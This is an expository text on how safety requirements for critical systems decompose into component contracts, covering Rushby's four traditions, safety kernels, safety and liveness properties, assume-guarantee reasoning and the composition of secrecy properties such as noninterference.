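The usual condition ensures that the implementation loses nothing. The added condition excludes the loop. "Stage 3 sends data to stage 1" does not follow from the designer's description, so its translation must not follow from the programmer's description. The lower level may still contain details that the higher level has no terms for. Riemenschneider, in *A Simplified Method for Establishing the Correctness of Architectural Refinements*, says that the lower level must not add anything the designer could have expressed at the higher level.

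Two implementations can each pass this test but fail it when combined. Suppose data flows from A to B in one design and from B to C in another. In the first implementation, A writes to a variable called x, and in the second, C reads from a variable called x. When an engineer joins the two programs, A can send data straight to C, although neither design includes that connection. Moriconi and Qian avoid this by letting the two designs share only a component such as B and possibly the points where other components connect to it.

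Some practical experience supports checks of this general kind. Riemenschneider (1998), in *Composing Megamodules and Megaprograms*, reports that an earlier tool called PegaSys helped find several bugs in the structural descriptions of control systems with 100,000 to a million lines of code. He does not say whether any of the bugs were unwanted connections.

The rule can forbid only connections that can be described at the higher level. In the earlier heating example, electrical noise from the timer reached the thermostat, and a diagram of data flows cannot show or exclude that. Rushby gives a more alarming case in a footnote. Authorising the release of certain weapons required many independent code sequences, and analysts concluded that the probability of doing it by accident was less than 2⁻⁴²⁹, or about 1 in 10¹²⁹. But the program compared the codes in a way that would make every comparison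 succeed if one particular bit in the processor became stuck at 0, a fault that a calculation about codes could not account for.

### One stalled program, judged at two levels

The reactor trip program shows how the same event can be judged differently at different levels of description. Suppose the protection system monitors four variables and shuts the reactor down if at least two are tripped. The program checks two of them, finds both within their limits, and then stalls. A watchdog timer, which interrupts programs that run for too long, stops it, and the protection system acts on the marks as they stand.

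| Before checking, the program marks every variable as | The two unchecked variables are | Final marks | Reactor | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untripped | within limits | all correct | keeps running | safe |
| untripped | over their limits | two wrong | keeps running | unsafe |
| tripped | within limits | two wrong | shuts down | safe |
| tripped | over their limits | all correct | shuts down | safe |

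At the level of the program, every row is a failure, because the program never finished its checks. An analyst who judged the two versions by their marks might prefer the one that starts with every variable untripped. Reactor variables are nearly always within their limits, so that version's marks would usually be correct after a stall. At the level of the plant, the version that starts with every variable tripped is better, even though its marks would usually be wrong, because a needless shutdown loses some electricity but a missed one could release radiation.

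A wider boundary might change the verdict again. The third row is safe for the plant, but if the reactor supplies a city on a freezing night and the grid has no power to spare, a needless shutdown could kill people.

### Whether a wide boundary makes safety untestable

An analyst can always widen the system boundary, from the plant to the grid and then to the city. A sceptic might say that a claim of safety eventually covers so much that no test could support it. Jackson supports this concern by writing that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson similarly argues that simulation can only show that engineers have handled the situations they thought of. She notes that autonomous cars have still had accidents on real roads after developers put them through billions of simulated cases.

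Drawing a narrow boundary around a program does not guarantee that a claim about it can be tested. Rushby explains that demonstrating a typical time to failure of n hours takes roughly n hours of testing without a failure. A program that may fail only once in a billion hours would therefore need about 114,000 years of testing.

Wide claims are often hard to test because of the words they use. Jackson advises engineers to build their descriptions from things that people can recognise reliably. Even "flight" causes trouble in a system for managing an airline, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. "Two aircraft came within two miles and 1,000 feet of each other" meets his standard, since it can be checked against radar records, but "the pilot was alert" does not. Regulators can instead check something measurable, such as hours since the pilot last slept. A well-rested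 pilot may still be looking the wrong way, so passing this check does not prove that the pilot was alert.

The scheme E, S ⊢ R also divides a broad claim into parts that different people can check. A logician can check whether R follows from E and S, a supplier can test S, and an inspector can measure how far the lift coasts. Nobody can show by testing that every item in E will stay true. The sceptic is therefore right that testing cannot establish that a system is safe without qualification, but it can check, at least in part, whether the system is safe under listed conditions.

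A supplier can also abuse the list of conditions, E, by adding conditions that exclude awkward hazards. Almost any product can be made to pass this way. A warehouse robot, for instance, could be declared safe provided that nobody walks near it. Rushby limits air traffic control's responsibility to hazards "reasonably considered within its purview", which is reasonable only if someone else is responsible for the remaining hazards. Each assumption therefore needs someone responsible for making it hold. Air traffic control assumes that pilots are competent, and regulators are responsible for ensuring that they are. The lift's program relies on a coasting distance of 8 inches, which a maintenance firm can preserve by keeping the brake adjusted. But nobody can make every touchdown firm enough to compress both legs of the landing gear, so a braking system needs a specification that doesn't depend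 on that assumption.

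## Rushby's four views of critical systems

One engineer writing that braking specification might concentrate on making the brakes work whenever a pilot needs them, and another on making sure that the thrust reversers never open in flight. In his 1994 survey, Rushby traces such differences to four traditions in the design of critical systems: dependability, safety engineering, security and real time. Each tradition has a different definition of system failure, which affects how much of the work a designer can assign to a single component.

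### Dependability

The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie introduced "dependability" in 1985 as a general term for reliability, safety, security and several related properties. A dependable system is one whose users can justifiably rely on its service, and a failure is any departure from the service required. Each failure begins with a fault, such as a programming mistake, a broken part or electrical interference. The fault damages the system's internal state, and the damaged part of that state is an error. For example, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the warehouse robot's stored map, but the robot fails only when it drives down the wrong aisle, perhaps hours later.

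Fault tolerance, the typical mechanism of this tradition, means dealing with errors before they affect the service. A system can restore an earlier copy of its state, or several computers can perform the same calculation and take a majority vote. Designers therefore need to know how a component behaves when it breaks. A crash, in which a computer stops, is easier to handle than a "Byzantine" fault, in which it may send different wrong answers to different neighbours. Rushby explains that a designer with four computers can build a system that survives any single fault, including a Byzantine one, or a system that survives up to three crashes. But the first design fails if two computers crash, and the second fails after one Byzantine fault.

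Much of this work divides neatly among components. A designer can give each one a normal specification and a separate specification for how it may fail, then show that the whole still delivers acceptable service when some components meet only their failure specifications. But voting also requires that the computers rarely fail together, which no supplier can demonstrate by testing one computer. This assumption is doubtful for software. Rushby cites experiments in which programs written independently for the same task failed together often enough to matter, which is one reason engineers cannot calculate extremely low failure rates for software in this way.

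### Meeting the requirements and still being unsafe

The dependability tradition defines safety as the absence of catastrophic failures, which are those with consequences incommensurably worse than the benefit of normal service. Rushby reports several objections to this definition. One is that it should not take the benefit into account, because people normally judge safety by the harm alone. Under the definition, a more useful machine could do more damage before its failures counted as catastrophic. Defining safety as freedom from accidents easily fixes this problem.

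The more serious objection is that if a failure is a departure from the required service, a system that delivers exactly that service has not failed and so cannot be unsafe by this definition. The warehouse robot whose designer required only that it stop for stationary obstacles would count as safe even if it hit a walking worker. Rushby points out that this conflicts with evidence from Leveson and from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in high-risk industries. Both maintain that most accidents result from poor foresight and from wrong or incomplete requirements.

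Rushby allows the earlier reply that unwritten requirements count too. On this view, the important thing is having some way to tell when a system has gone wrong. This keeps the definition workable but does little to help with decomposition, because a designer cannot give the sensor's supplier a requirement that nobody has yet recognised.

Rushby also objects on practical grounds that methods aimed directly at safety might be better at dealing with unsafe requirements. An engineer in the dependability tradition who worries about such requirements will probably look for better ways to collect and write requirements in general. Rushby ends the survey by agreeing with the safety engineers that a computer system is critical if its malfunction could have unacceptable consequences. "Malfunction" is an odd word here, since his abstract says that even the correct operation of a system can have serious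 consequences if its requirements are flawed.

### Safety engineering

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. They count any behaviour that creates a hazard as a failure, whether or not it violates a specification. Rushby says the dependability tradition tries to make a system work well as much as possible, while safety engineering tries to limit how badly it can fail, though he admits this contrast is close to caricature.

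The difference in starting point can expose mistakes that ordinary testing misses. Leveson and Harvey assumed that a spacecraft's control program had caused a dangerous condition, and traced backwards through the code to find how it could have done so. The analysis covered more than 1,250 lines in two days and found a sequence of events that could have destroyed the spacecraft, which an independent group had missed when testing the program earlier. This is a single case reported by people promoting the method, but it shows that the two approaches can find different faults.

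The typical mechanisms are physical or software devices that keep a system in safe states (lockins), keep it out of hazardous ones (lockouts) or force events into a safe order (interlocks). A switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the door to high-voltage equipment is an interlock. An engineer can put a protection in a component, but only after analysing the whole system to decide which protection the system needs. The new component can also create hazards. Rushby's example is a fire suppression system, which might go off when there is no fire. He reports that safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard where they can, as when engineers replaced pure oxygen with air during ground operations after the Apollo 1 fire.

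### Security

In the security tradition, the main failure is disclosing information to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Bell-La Padula, a widely used rule from the 1970s, lets a program read data classified at or below its own level and write data classified at or above it. A program working for someone with top-secret clearance may read a public file but may not write to it, because the program could copy secrets into the file.

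Designers enforce such rules with a security kernel, a small program that controls all access to data. A 1972 US Air Force planning study set out the conditions for this kind of mechanism. It must enforce the rules correctly, be small enough to analyse completely, handle every access, and protect itself from tampering. If it meets these conditions, none of the other software on the computer needs to be trustworthy. Of the four traditions, security comes closest to placing a critical property of the whole system in one component.

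Even a kernel does not make security entirely a property of one component. Rushby says that designers can rarely bring every security-critical function inside the kernel, so they must also trust some programs outside it. Programs can also leak information through covert channels, by using shared resources. For example, a secret program could fill and empty a shared disk in a pattern that a public program reads as a code. This would not break the Bell and La Padula rule, because the secret program would never write to a public file. Two systems that are each secure may also not form a secure system when engineers connect them.

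### Real-time systems

A real-time system can fail by producing the right answer too late or, sometimes, too early. In a "hard" real-time system, one missed deadline may be catastrophic, while in a "soft" one a late answer is merely less useful.

Deadlines for components often come from a hazard of the whole system. In one of Rushby's examples, cars and trains must not be on a level crossing at the same time. Suppose the fastest train takes 30 seconds to travel from a sensor to the crossing, the gate takes 12 seconds to come down, and the designer allows 8 seconds for cars to clear the rails. The gate's controller then has 10 seconds to react after the sensor detects a train. Its supplier can meet that deadline without knowing anything about railways, but a faster train would require a shorter deadline.

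Whether the controller meets the deadline depends on what else its processor has to do. Rushby describes one task that needs 100 milliseconds of processing every 400 milliseconds and another that needs 5 milliseconds every 50. The traditional solution is a cyclic executive, which runs tasks in a fixed rotation of time slots. It is predictable, but the programmer has to split the long task into pieces so that the short one can run on time, and adding a new task may require reworking the whole schedule. A priority-driven scheduler instead interrupts the long task whenever the short one is due.

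One version, rate monotonic scheduling, gives the highest priority to the tasks that run most often. Rushby reports a theorem that every task will then finish before it is next due if the tasks together need no more than 69% of the processor's time. The two tasks in his example need 25% and 10%, or 35% in total, so both meet their deadlines. Processor use is therefore compositional, like the maximum current of the heaters, and a designer can give each supplier a share of it. As with the heaters, the 69% limit also rules out some combinations that would work, since typical sets of tasks can use between 88% and 98% of the processor without missing a deadline.

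The original theorem assumed that tasks do not wait for one another. Suppose a low-priority task has locked a file that a high-priority task needs. A medium-priority task that doesn't use the file can interrupt the low-priority one, and the high-priority task must then wait for both. This problem would not show up in the percentages. A common remedy is to temporarily give the task holding the lock the priority of the task it is delaying.

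### What a safety kernel can and cannot guarantee

In *Kernels for Safety?* (1989), Rushby considered whether a small kernel could keep a large computer system safe, the way a security kernel is meant to keep one secure. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not. His later survey adds that a kernel cannot prevent faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, because a kernel influences other programs mainly by withholding things from them. If the kernel offers no way to perform an action, and no other way exists, no program can perform it, however faulty or malicious. But the kernel cannot make a program perform a needed action, even when it offers a way to do so.

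Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restates Rushby's formal condition for a kernel that maintains a safety requirement P:

∀α ∈ op* · P(α).

Here op stands for any operation inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all sequences of such operations. The condition means that P holds after every sequence α, whatever the rest of the software does. Ammann adds that P may refer only to things under the kernel's control. The formula also shows the limit on kernels, because op* includes the empty sequence, in which the software does nothing. "The two lights are never green together" can hold after that sequence, but "the control rods have dropped" cannot if the rods started raised.

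Ammann tested the idea by designing a kernel for traffic lights. In normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions must be red. A yellow light must last for a minimum of 3 to 25.5 seconds, depending on the direction, and conflicting directions must have been red for long enough before a light turns green. After an error, the lights must flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes. Other software can request a light change, but the kernel makes the change only if it satisfies these rules. Ammann applied the rules to a faulty traffic-light program from an earlier paper and found that the kernel would have caught the fault, an attempt to turn a green light red without showing yellow first.

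Ammann deliberately left out the traffic standard's minimum time for green lights because an ambulance may need to cut a green light short. Nothing in the kernel makes a light turn green, so a program that never requested a change could leave one road on red all day without breaking any rule, and some drivers might eventually drive through the red light. The kernel also has no control over a short circuit that lights two green lamps at once. Traffic signals already have a separate hardware unit for that. It uses the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds for every junction, so it would accept a 5-second change at a junction that needed 6, which the kernel would reject.

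Real machines need both kinds of guarantee. Knight and Wika's *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* lists 42 safety rules for an experimental device that moves a small magnet through a patient's brain, and 43 for a research reactor at the University of Virginia. Some are prohibitions, which suit a kernel. The brain device must not switch on an X-ray source within 0.2 seconds of switching it off, and the reactor must not withdraw its control rods faster than 1.5 millimetres per second. Other rules require action. The reactor's regulating rod must be adjusted at least once a second, and the control rods must drop if power exceeds 125% of the permitted maximum. Knight and Wika were building a prototype kernel to enforce rules from six of their twelve categories. They left out the other six partly because of cost and performance.

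An engineer can sometimes turn a needed action into a prohibition. Suppose electromagnets hold a reactor's control rods above the core, and the kernel allows them current for only one second at a time. It renews the current only after receiving a fresh set of readings, all within their limits. If the monitoring software stalls, no readings arrive, the current stops and the rods fall. The kernel is still only withholding current, and it guarantees nothing more. A safe shutdown also requires accurate readings and rods that don't jam. This design uses the same idea as the trip program that starts with every variable tripped, and it also needs a safe state to fall back on.

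Falling back on a safe state also disrupts service, which an attacker can exploit. *How secure is ERTMS?*, a security analysis of the European railway traffic management system, describes the system's general philosophy as stopping the train if in doubt. This makes it hard for an attacker to cause an accident but possible to halt a train at a time and place of their choosing.

Later research studied prohibitions more rigorously. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Such a monitor can stop a program that is about to take a forbidden step, but because it can react only to what has happened so far, it can't tell whether the program will ever take a required one. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* reports a computer-checked proof that a real operating-system kernel, written in C, limits what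 each program can write to. The limit does not ensure that a program writes anything useful.

### Interaction and coupling

Rushby once sorted critical properties into "positive" and "negative" ones. He found that this helped identify jobs for a kernel but did not otherwise help predict which properties would conflict in the same system. For the survey, he instead used two attributes from Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

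Interaction ranges from linear to complex. In a linear system, each component affects only those downstream of it, while in a complex one, a component may take part in many sequences of events. For instance, fuel on an aircraft is upstream of the engines, but its distribution among the tanks also affects the aircraft's balance. Coupling ranges from loose to tight, depending on how much slack the system has. A craft workshop can usually cope if a delivery is late or somebody does two jobs in the wrong order, but a production line that receives its parts just in time cannot.

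Rushby argues that critical properties are compatible if they call for similar kinds of interaction and coupling, and that designers otherwise have to compromise to combine them. He places the properties and their associated techniques as follows.

| Interactions | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Safety; weak security | Strict security; fault masking; static real time |
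| Complex | Dynamic real time; fault tolerance | Global coordination |

Strict security, unlike weak security, rules out covert channels. To achieve this, a designer usually gives each classification level a fixed share of memory and processor time. A busy program cannot borrow from another level, because borrowing could be used to send a message. This makes the system tightly coupled. Even an ordinary consistency check can leak information. In Rushby's example, an aircraft can carry 20 tons, and a clerk knows that it holds 15 tons of unclassified cargo. If the computer refuses one more ton, the clerk can infer that the aircraft also holds more than 4 tons of secret cargo.

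Static real time uses a fixed timetable, such as a cyclic executive, in which a task that overruns can delay everything after it. Dynamic real time, which includes priority-driven scheduling, absorbs such delays better but lets tasks interrupt one another in many orders. Fault masking hides a fault by voting, while other forms of fault tolerance can add interactions by requiring components to exchange acknowledgements or return to earlier states. Global coordination covers systems such as a database that must keep identical copies in several cities. Activity in one city affects the others, and all of them may have to stop if the network between them breaks.

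Safety benefits from linear interactions, which people can understand and predict, and from loose coupling, which gives an operator or the system itself time to correct a hazard before it becomes an accident. Designers often have to give up one to get the other, as the two kinds of scheduling show. Rushby thinks linear interactions are likely to matter more for safety in most cases, although he says this depends on the application.

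### A space probe that could break its own timing rule

Fault tolerance often adds interactions, and safety calls for few. Rushby considers it disturbing, but not inevitable, to conclude that the two conflict. Safety suffers mainly from substantial interactions, while even the faintest can compromise security, and keeping data consistent may make a system easier to understand. But he also gives an example in which a mechanism for handling faults could itself create a hazard.

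A deep-space probe had two radio systems, on the S-band and X-band frequencies. One operating rule required the two transmitters to be switched on either less than 30 seconds or more than 6 minutes apart. Controllers checked the probe's normal command schedules against such rules. The probe also had fault-protection schedules, which started when it detected certain anomalies and prepared its radios to receive commands from Earth.

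Suppose the normal schedule switches on the S-band transmitter at noon and leaves the X-band transmitter off. Two minutes later, the probe detects an anomaly, and fault protection switches on the X-band transmitter. The rule forbids a two-minute gap. Neither schedule breaks the rule by itself, since each switches on only one transmitter. The fault-protection schedule might therefore pass all its tests and still damage the probe.

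Solving this locally would require two restrictions. Fault protection would have to wait just over six minutes before using the X-band system, so that any S-band transmission that began before the anomaly would be far enough in the past. The normal schedule would also have to be restricted, because if it were still running, it could switch on the S-band transmitter five minutes into the wait. Lutz and Wong explain in *Constraint Checking During Error Recovery* that recovery software may have to run at the same time as scientific observations or manoeuvres, which it must not disrupt. Both restrictions would cause delays during an emergency or an observation.

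The alternative is to check the schedules together. *Detecting unsafe error recovery schedules* (Lutz and Wong, 1992) presents an algorithm that looks for combinations of concurrent processes that may break rules about timing, order or data consistency. The work grew out of designing error recovery for the Galileo spacecraft. Somebody must still have written down the rule about the transmitters, but engineers can then find the dangerous combinations before launch, even though neither schedule contains the problem on its own.

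### What the classification implies for decomposition

Rushby admits that his classification has no strictly scientific basis. He says that the claim that safety goes with linear interactions and loose coupling can't be falsified, as Karl Popper required of a scientific theory. If an apparently linear system had an accident, a defender could say that it must have contained a complex interaction that nobody had noticed. "Coupling" is also vague. Rushby remarks that one has to ask what is coupled, but he leaves the term imprecise for his preliminary analysis. He still thinks the table has some explanatory and predictive value. It is probably best used as a guide to where trouble is likely.

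Safety requirements are likely to be difficult to decompose for systems in the complex row. If ten components form a chain in which each affects only the next, an engineer has nine connections to describe. If any of the ten can affect any other, the engineer has 45 pairs to consider, plus the effects that appear only when three or more components act together. A supplier's contract has to include an assumption about each influence that matters, so contracts for components in a complex system are longer and easier to get wrong.

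A fault can also move a design from the linear row to the complex one. In another of Rushby's examples, an aircraft engine disintegrates and its fragments cut hydraulic lines in the wing, which may cause the slats on the wing's leading edge to retract. No diagram of the working aircraft would show a path from the engine to the slats. An engineer who relies on linear interactions therefore has to make sure they stay linear after a fault.

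Inside a computer, a kernel can help with this. It can enforce a prohibition such as "this program never writes to that program's memory", whatever the programs do. Rushby recommends borrowing memory protection and control of communications from security for this purpose, and cites the Soviet Phobos spacecraft as an example of what can happen without such containment. A kernel cannot make the separated programs do their jobs, and it can do nothing about fragments of an engine. But by blocking undeclared connections between programs, it can make true one of the assumptions that their suppliers' contracts depend on.

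## Proofs about combining components

Even when a kernel blocks undeclared connections, someone must still show that the suppliers' contracts together imply the requirement on the whole system. Computer scientists have proved when this inference is valid. Their proofs can be exact because they concern idealised programs and wires. Some kinds of property always carry over from components to the whole, while others can fail in the whole even when every component has them.

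### Runs, safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A state records everything the model includes, such as a lift's position and whether its doors are open. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. For example, the property "the doors never open between floors" is the set of all runs in which the doors are never open between floors.

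Let Ω be the set of all infinite runs, F the set of all finite openings of runs, and σᵢ the first i states of the run σ. A property P is a formal safety property if

∀σ ∈ Ω: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0: ∀β ∈ Ω: σᵢβ ∉ P.

This is the earlier definition in symbols: by step i, no continuation β can repair the run. P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ F: ∃β ∈ Ω: αβ ∈ P.

This means that no finite opening α is beyond repair. Doors that have stayed shut for a year, for example, could still open tomorrow.

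Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. Suppose an alarm must sound until an operator acknowledges it, and an operator must eventually do so. The safety property is that the alarm never stops before the acknowledgement, and the liveness property is that the acknowledgement eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

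To see why, take any property P. Let C contain every run whose finite openings are all openings of runs in P. C is a safety property, because a run outside C has a finite opening that no run in P shares, so every continuation of that opening is also outside C. Let L contain every run that is in P or outside C. The runs in both C and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property, because every finite opening α can continue into a run in L. If α can continue into a run in P, that run is in L. If it cannot, every continuation of α is outside C and therefore in L.

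Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of floors left to travel.

Safety and liveness properties also behave differently when combined. The intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the intersection of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "the light eventually stays red forever" and "the light eventually stays green forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. A weakness of safety properties, as Abadi and Lamport (1993) point out in *Composing Specifications*, is that a system that does nothing satisfies any of them.

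### When connection only removes runs

Let T₁ be the set of runs that can occur when component 1 follows its program and everything else does whatever it likes, and define T₂ in the same way for component 2. When both components are present, only runs in both sets can occur. If every run in T₁ has the property P₁, and every run in T₂ has P₂, then

T₁ ∩ T₂ ⊆ P₁ ∩ P₂.

So the whole has both properties. That completes the proof, which works for any two properties of runs. This is why the 7.5 A limits on the two heaters are enough to protect their shared circuit. The proof holds even if the components have feedback or nonlinear effects, although Leveson lists the absence of these among the conditions for analysing components separately.

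T₁ is hard to define because it has to cover every way the surroundings might behave. The 850-watt heater passed its test at 120 volts, but the test covered only some of its runs, and the dangerous ones occurred at lower voltages. Similarly, if electrical noise from a timer can corrupt a thermostat's signal, the thermostat's set has to include runs with a corrupted signal from the start. If an engineer leaves them out, connecting the timer will add runs instead of removing them.

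Connecting components can also rule out every possible run. If one controller always holds a valve open and another always holds it shut, no run satisfies both, so every property holds trivially. Abadi and Lamport (1995) warn in *Conjoining Specifications* that an inconsistent specification implies anything but describes no system.

Few components can be guaranteed to do much in every environment. A logic circuit is designed for input voltages that represent 0 or 1, and Abadi and Lamport note that it may produce an improper output if an input is halfway between the two. Its supplier will therefore want a contract that guarantees a property M only if the environment satisfies an assumption E.

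### Components that rely on each other

The assumption can be much simpler than a full description of the neighbouring component. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If a is 12 and b is 18, they become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6.

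Suppose a programmer rebuilds the first process so that it copies b and then subtracts the copy. If b changes in between, the process might subtract an outdated number. To prove that the rebuilt process works correctly, the programmer needs only one fact about the second process, which is that it never changes b while a is larger. If the programmer rebuilds the second process in the same way, its proof requires the matching fact about the first. Each proof then assumes that the other process behaves well, which looks circular.

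Abadi and Lamport show that such circular reasoning is sometimes sound and sometimes not. In a sound case, two variables, c and d, both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. The first process guarantees that c always equals 0, assuming that d always does, and the second guarantees that d always equals 0, assuming that c always does. The circular argument correctly concludes that both variables stay at 0.

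If "eventually equals 1" replaces "always equals 0", each process still keeps its contract, because it copies whatever the other produces. The circular argument then implies that both variables will eventually equal 1, but both stay at 0 forever.

The difference is whether one process has to violate its contract first. For c or d to stop being 0, one process would have to change its variable while the other variable was still 0, which its contract forbids. Failing to produce a 1, which Abadi and Lamport call a sin of omission, happens at no particular instant, so neither process is ever the first to fail.

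They make this precise by requiring each guarantee to outlast its assumption by one step. Write E ▷ M if M holds whenever E does and, for every n ≥ 0,

if E holds for the first n states, then M holds for the first n + 1 states.

Suppose two components satisfy M₂ ▷ M₁ and M₁ ▷ M₂. Both guarantees hold trivially for the first zero states, so both hold for the first state, then for the first two, and so on. If M₁ and M₂ are formal safety properties, they hold forever, because any violation would have to occur at some finite point in the run. The argument doesn't work for liveness properties, because every finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies them, so holding for any finite number of states doesn't show that they are ever satisfied.

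The heater example shows why the extra step matters. Suppose two 800-watt heaters hold their power constant, like the earlier ones, on a 120-volt supply with 0.5 ohms of wiring. Each heater draws at most 7.2 A as long as it receives at least 112 volts. The wiring delivers at least 112 volts as long as the total current is no more than 15 A, and the two heaters draw at most 14.4 A. Both assumptions seem to hold. But the equations have a second solution at about 7 volts, where each heater draws about 113 A. In that state both assumptions are false, so neither the heaters nor the wiring violates its guarantee. The circular argument rules this state out only if the heaters start switched off and neither the current nor the voltage can leave its range until the other already has.

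Deadlines can expose a failed circular argument. Suppose two warehouse robots meet in a narrow aisle, and each is contracted to back out eventually, provided that the other eventually does. Each robot starts reversing one second after seeing the other reverse. Both robots keep their contracts, and both wait forever. Replacing "eventually" with "within 10 seconds" turns the contracts into formal safety properties. If the other robot starts reversing in the last half-second, this one starts too late and breaks its contract, even though its assumption held. Its supplier could discover the fault by testing one robot alone.

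For a system of n components, let E be the assumption about the system's surroundings and M the guarantee for the whole. When all of these are formal safety properties, the engineer has to prove two things:

E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ Eᵢ, for each component i, and

E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ M.

If every component satisfies its contract Eᵢ ▷ Mᵢ, the whole system maintains M for at least as long as its environment maintains E. Abadi and Lamport's full theorem adds a condition that makes M hold at least one step longer than E, so that the system can serve as a component of a larger system. The theorem also allows guarantees to include liveness properties, but each assumption must follow from the safety parts of the guarantees alone.

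Trying to prove these implications can reveal an unstated assumption. Abadi and Lamport join two queues in series, each able to hold N items, and want to show that they work as one queue holding 2N + 1, with the extra item in the channel between them. In a model where only one component may act at each step, the obvious contracts do not imply this, because nothing in them stops both queues from acting at once. Abadi and Lamport had to add a separate assumption that the queues never do so.

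The method saves more work on some systems than on others. Kurshan and Lamport used it on a multiplier circuit built from smaller multipliers, so that automatic procedures could check parts of a proof that people had previously guided entirely by hand. But Abadi and Lamport say decomposition simplifies a proof only if each component works under a simple assumption about the others, which is less likely where many components affect one another. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, show that several sound circular rules cannot prove every true property of a combined system, and they offer one that can. Lamport's later paper, *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, is more sceptical about whether such theorems are worth the effort.

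### Why secrecy is different

Safety engineers often want to show that one component cannot affect another, for instance that a car's entertainment system cannot change how the brakes respond. Security researchers studied this kind of requirement first, as a way to keep secrets. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes the best-known version, which Goguen and Meseguer called noninterference. It applies to systems whose inputs determine their outputs. Such a system has noninterference if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs never changes the public outputs.

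Many systems also involve chance, or timing that the model leaves open. For these, McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, uses generalized noninterference, which he credits to Daryl McCullough. It requires that for any two runs s and t, some run has the secret inputs of s and the public inputs and outputs of t. Someone who sees only the public inputs and outputs then cannot rule out any secret input, because some run with that input would have looked the same.

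McLean shows that no set of runs can express such a requirement. A system U that can produce every possible run keeps secrets, because its public outputs are compatible with any secret input. A second system V produces only those runs of U in which each secret input appears as a public output one step later, so V leaks. If secrecy were a set P of runs, P would contain every run of U, and therefore every run of V, so V would count as secure even though it leaks.

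Removing runs can therefore destroy secrecy, although it can never destroy a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A programmer can do this by accident. Suppose a specification allows a screen to show any digit at any time, and the programmer saves effort by showing a secret digit from memory. The program then leaks the secret, even though the specification allows every run of the program.

### Two secure machines that leak

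Connecting components also removes runs. McCullough used this to build an insecure system from two secure machines, and McLean explains how the example works.

Machine A receives secret jobs and sends one secret result for each. A public user can send it the message "cancel". A eventually sends its own public "cancel". If it has finished every job it received by then, it may or may not also display "nothing to cancel". Machine B works the same way, except that it sends no "cancel" and checks its jobs when the user's message arrives.

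Each machine keeps its jobs secret when used alone. If "nothing to cancel" appears, there may have been no jobs, or the machine may have already finished a thousand. If it does not appear, that may be chance.

Now an engineer connects A and B so that A's results go to B as new jobs, B's results go back to A as new jobs, and A's "cancel" goes to B. Once a secret job enters, it circulates between the machines. In McLean's account, messages between them take no time, so the job must be inside one machine or the other when the "cancel" passes from A to B, and that machine cannot display "nothing to cancel". If both machines display "nothing to cancel", the public user knows that there was no secret job.

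McLean calculates the probabilities assuming that each machine, when allowed to display the message, does so half the time, and that nobody controls which machine has the job.

| Machines displaying "nothing to cancel" | No secret job | A secret job circulating |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 0% |
| Only A | 25% | 25% |
| Only B | 25% | 25% |
| Neither | 25% | 50% |

A malicious program with access to secrets could send a 1 by submitting a job and a 0 by holding all jobs back. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per use, so leaking a 100-bit key would take roughly 600 uses. On its own, each machine might leak nothing. If it finished its jobs faster than the program could submit them, there would never be anything to cancel, and the display would appear half the time whatever the program did.

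Connecting the machines causes the leak because it rules out the runs that hid each machine's secret jobs. Machine A has runs with a secret job and the message "nothing to cancel", and so does machine B. Once they are connected, however, a run of A can occur only together with a run of B in which every result from one machine arrives as a job at the other. Generalized noninterference requires such a pair of runs to exist with both a secret job and two displays, but none does.

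### Properties that survive connection

McLean identifies feedback as the cause. If A sends messages to B but receives nothing back, and B can accept whatever A sends, then the combined system satisfies generalized noninterference whenever A and B both do. Zakinthinos and Lee also prove that connecting components without feedback preserves noninterference, as McCullough had conjectured, and they give a way to connect components with feedback that preserves it too.

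A designer who needs feedback can instead require each component to have a stricter property. McCullough proposed one called restrictiveness, and Brackin and colleagues report a proof that a system has it if all its components do. Since his two machines leak when connected, at least one of them must lack restrictiveness. McLean offers a simpler property, separability, under which any secret activity can occur alongside any public activity. It is also preserved when components are connected with feedback, but it forbids public events from affecting secret ones. A separable system could not, for example, record public activity in an audit file and send that file out on a secret channel.

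Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later developed a general theory of such requirements, which they called hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system whose set of runs is T satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H. An ordinary property P corresponds to the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P. Clarkson and Schneider also extended Alpern and Schneider's theorem, showing that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

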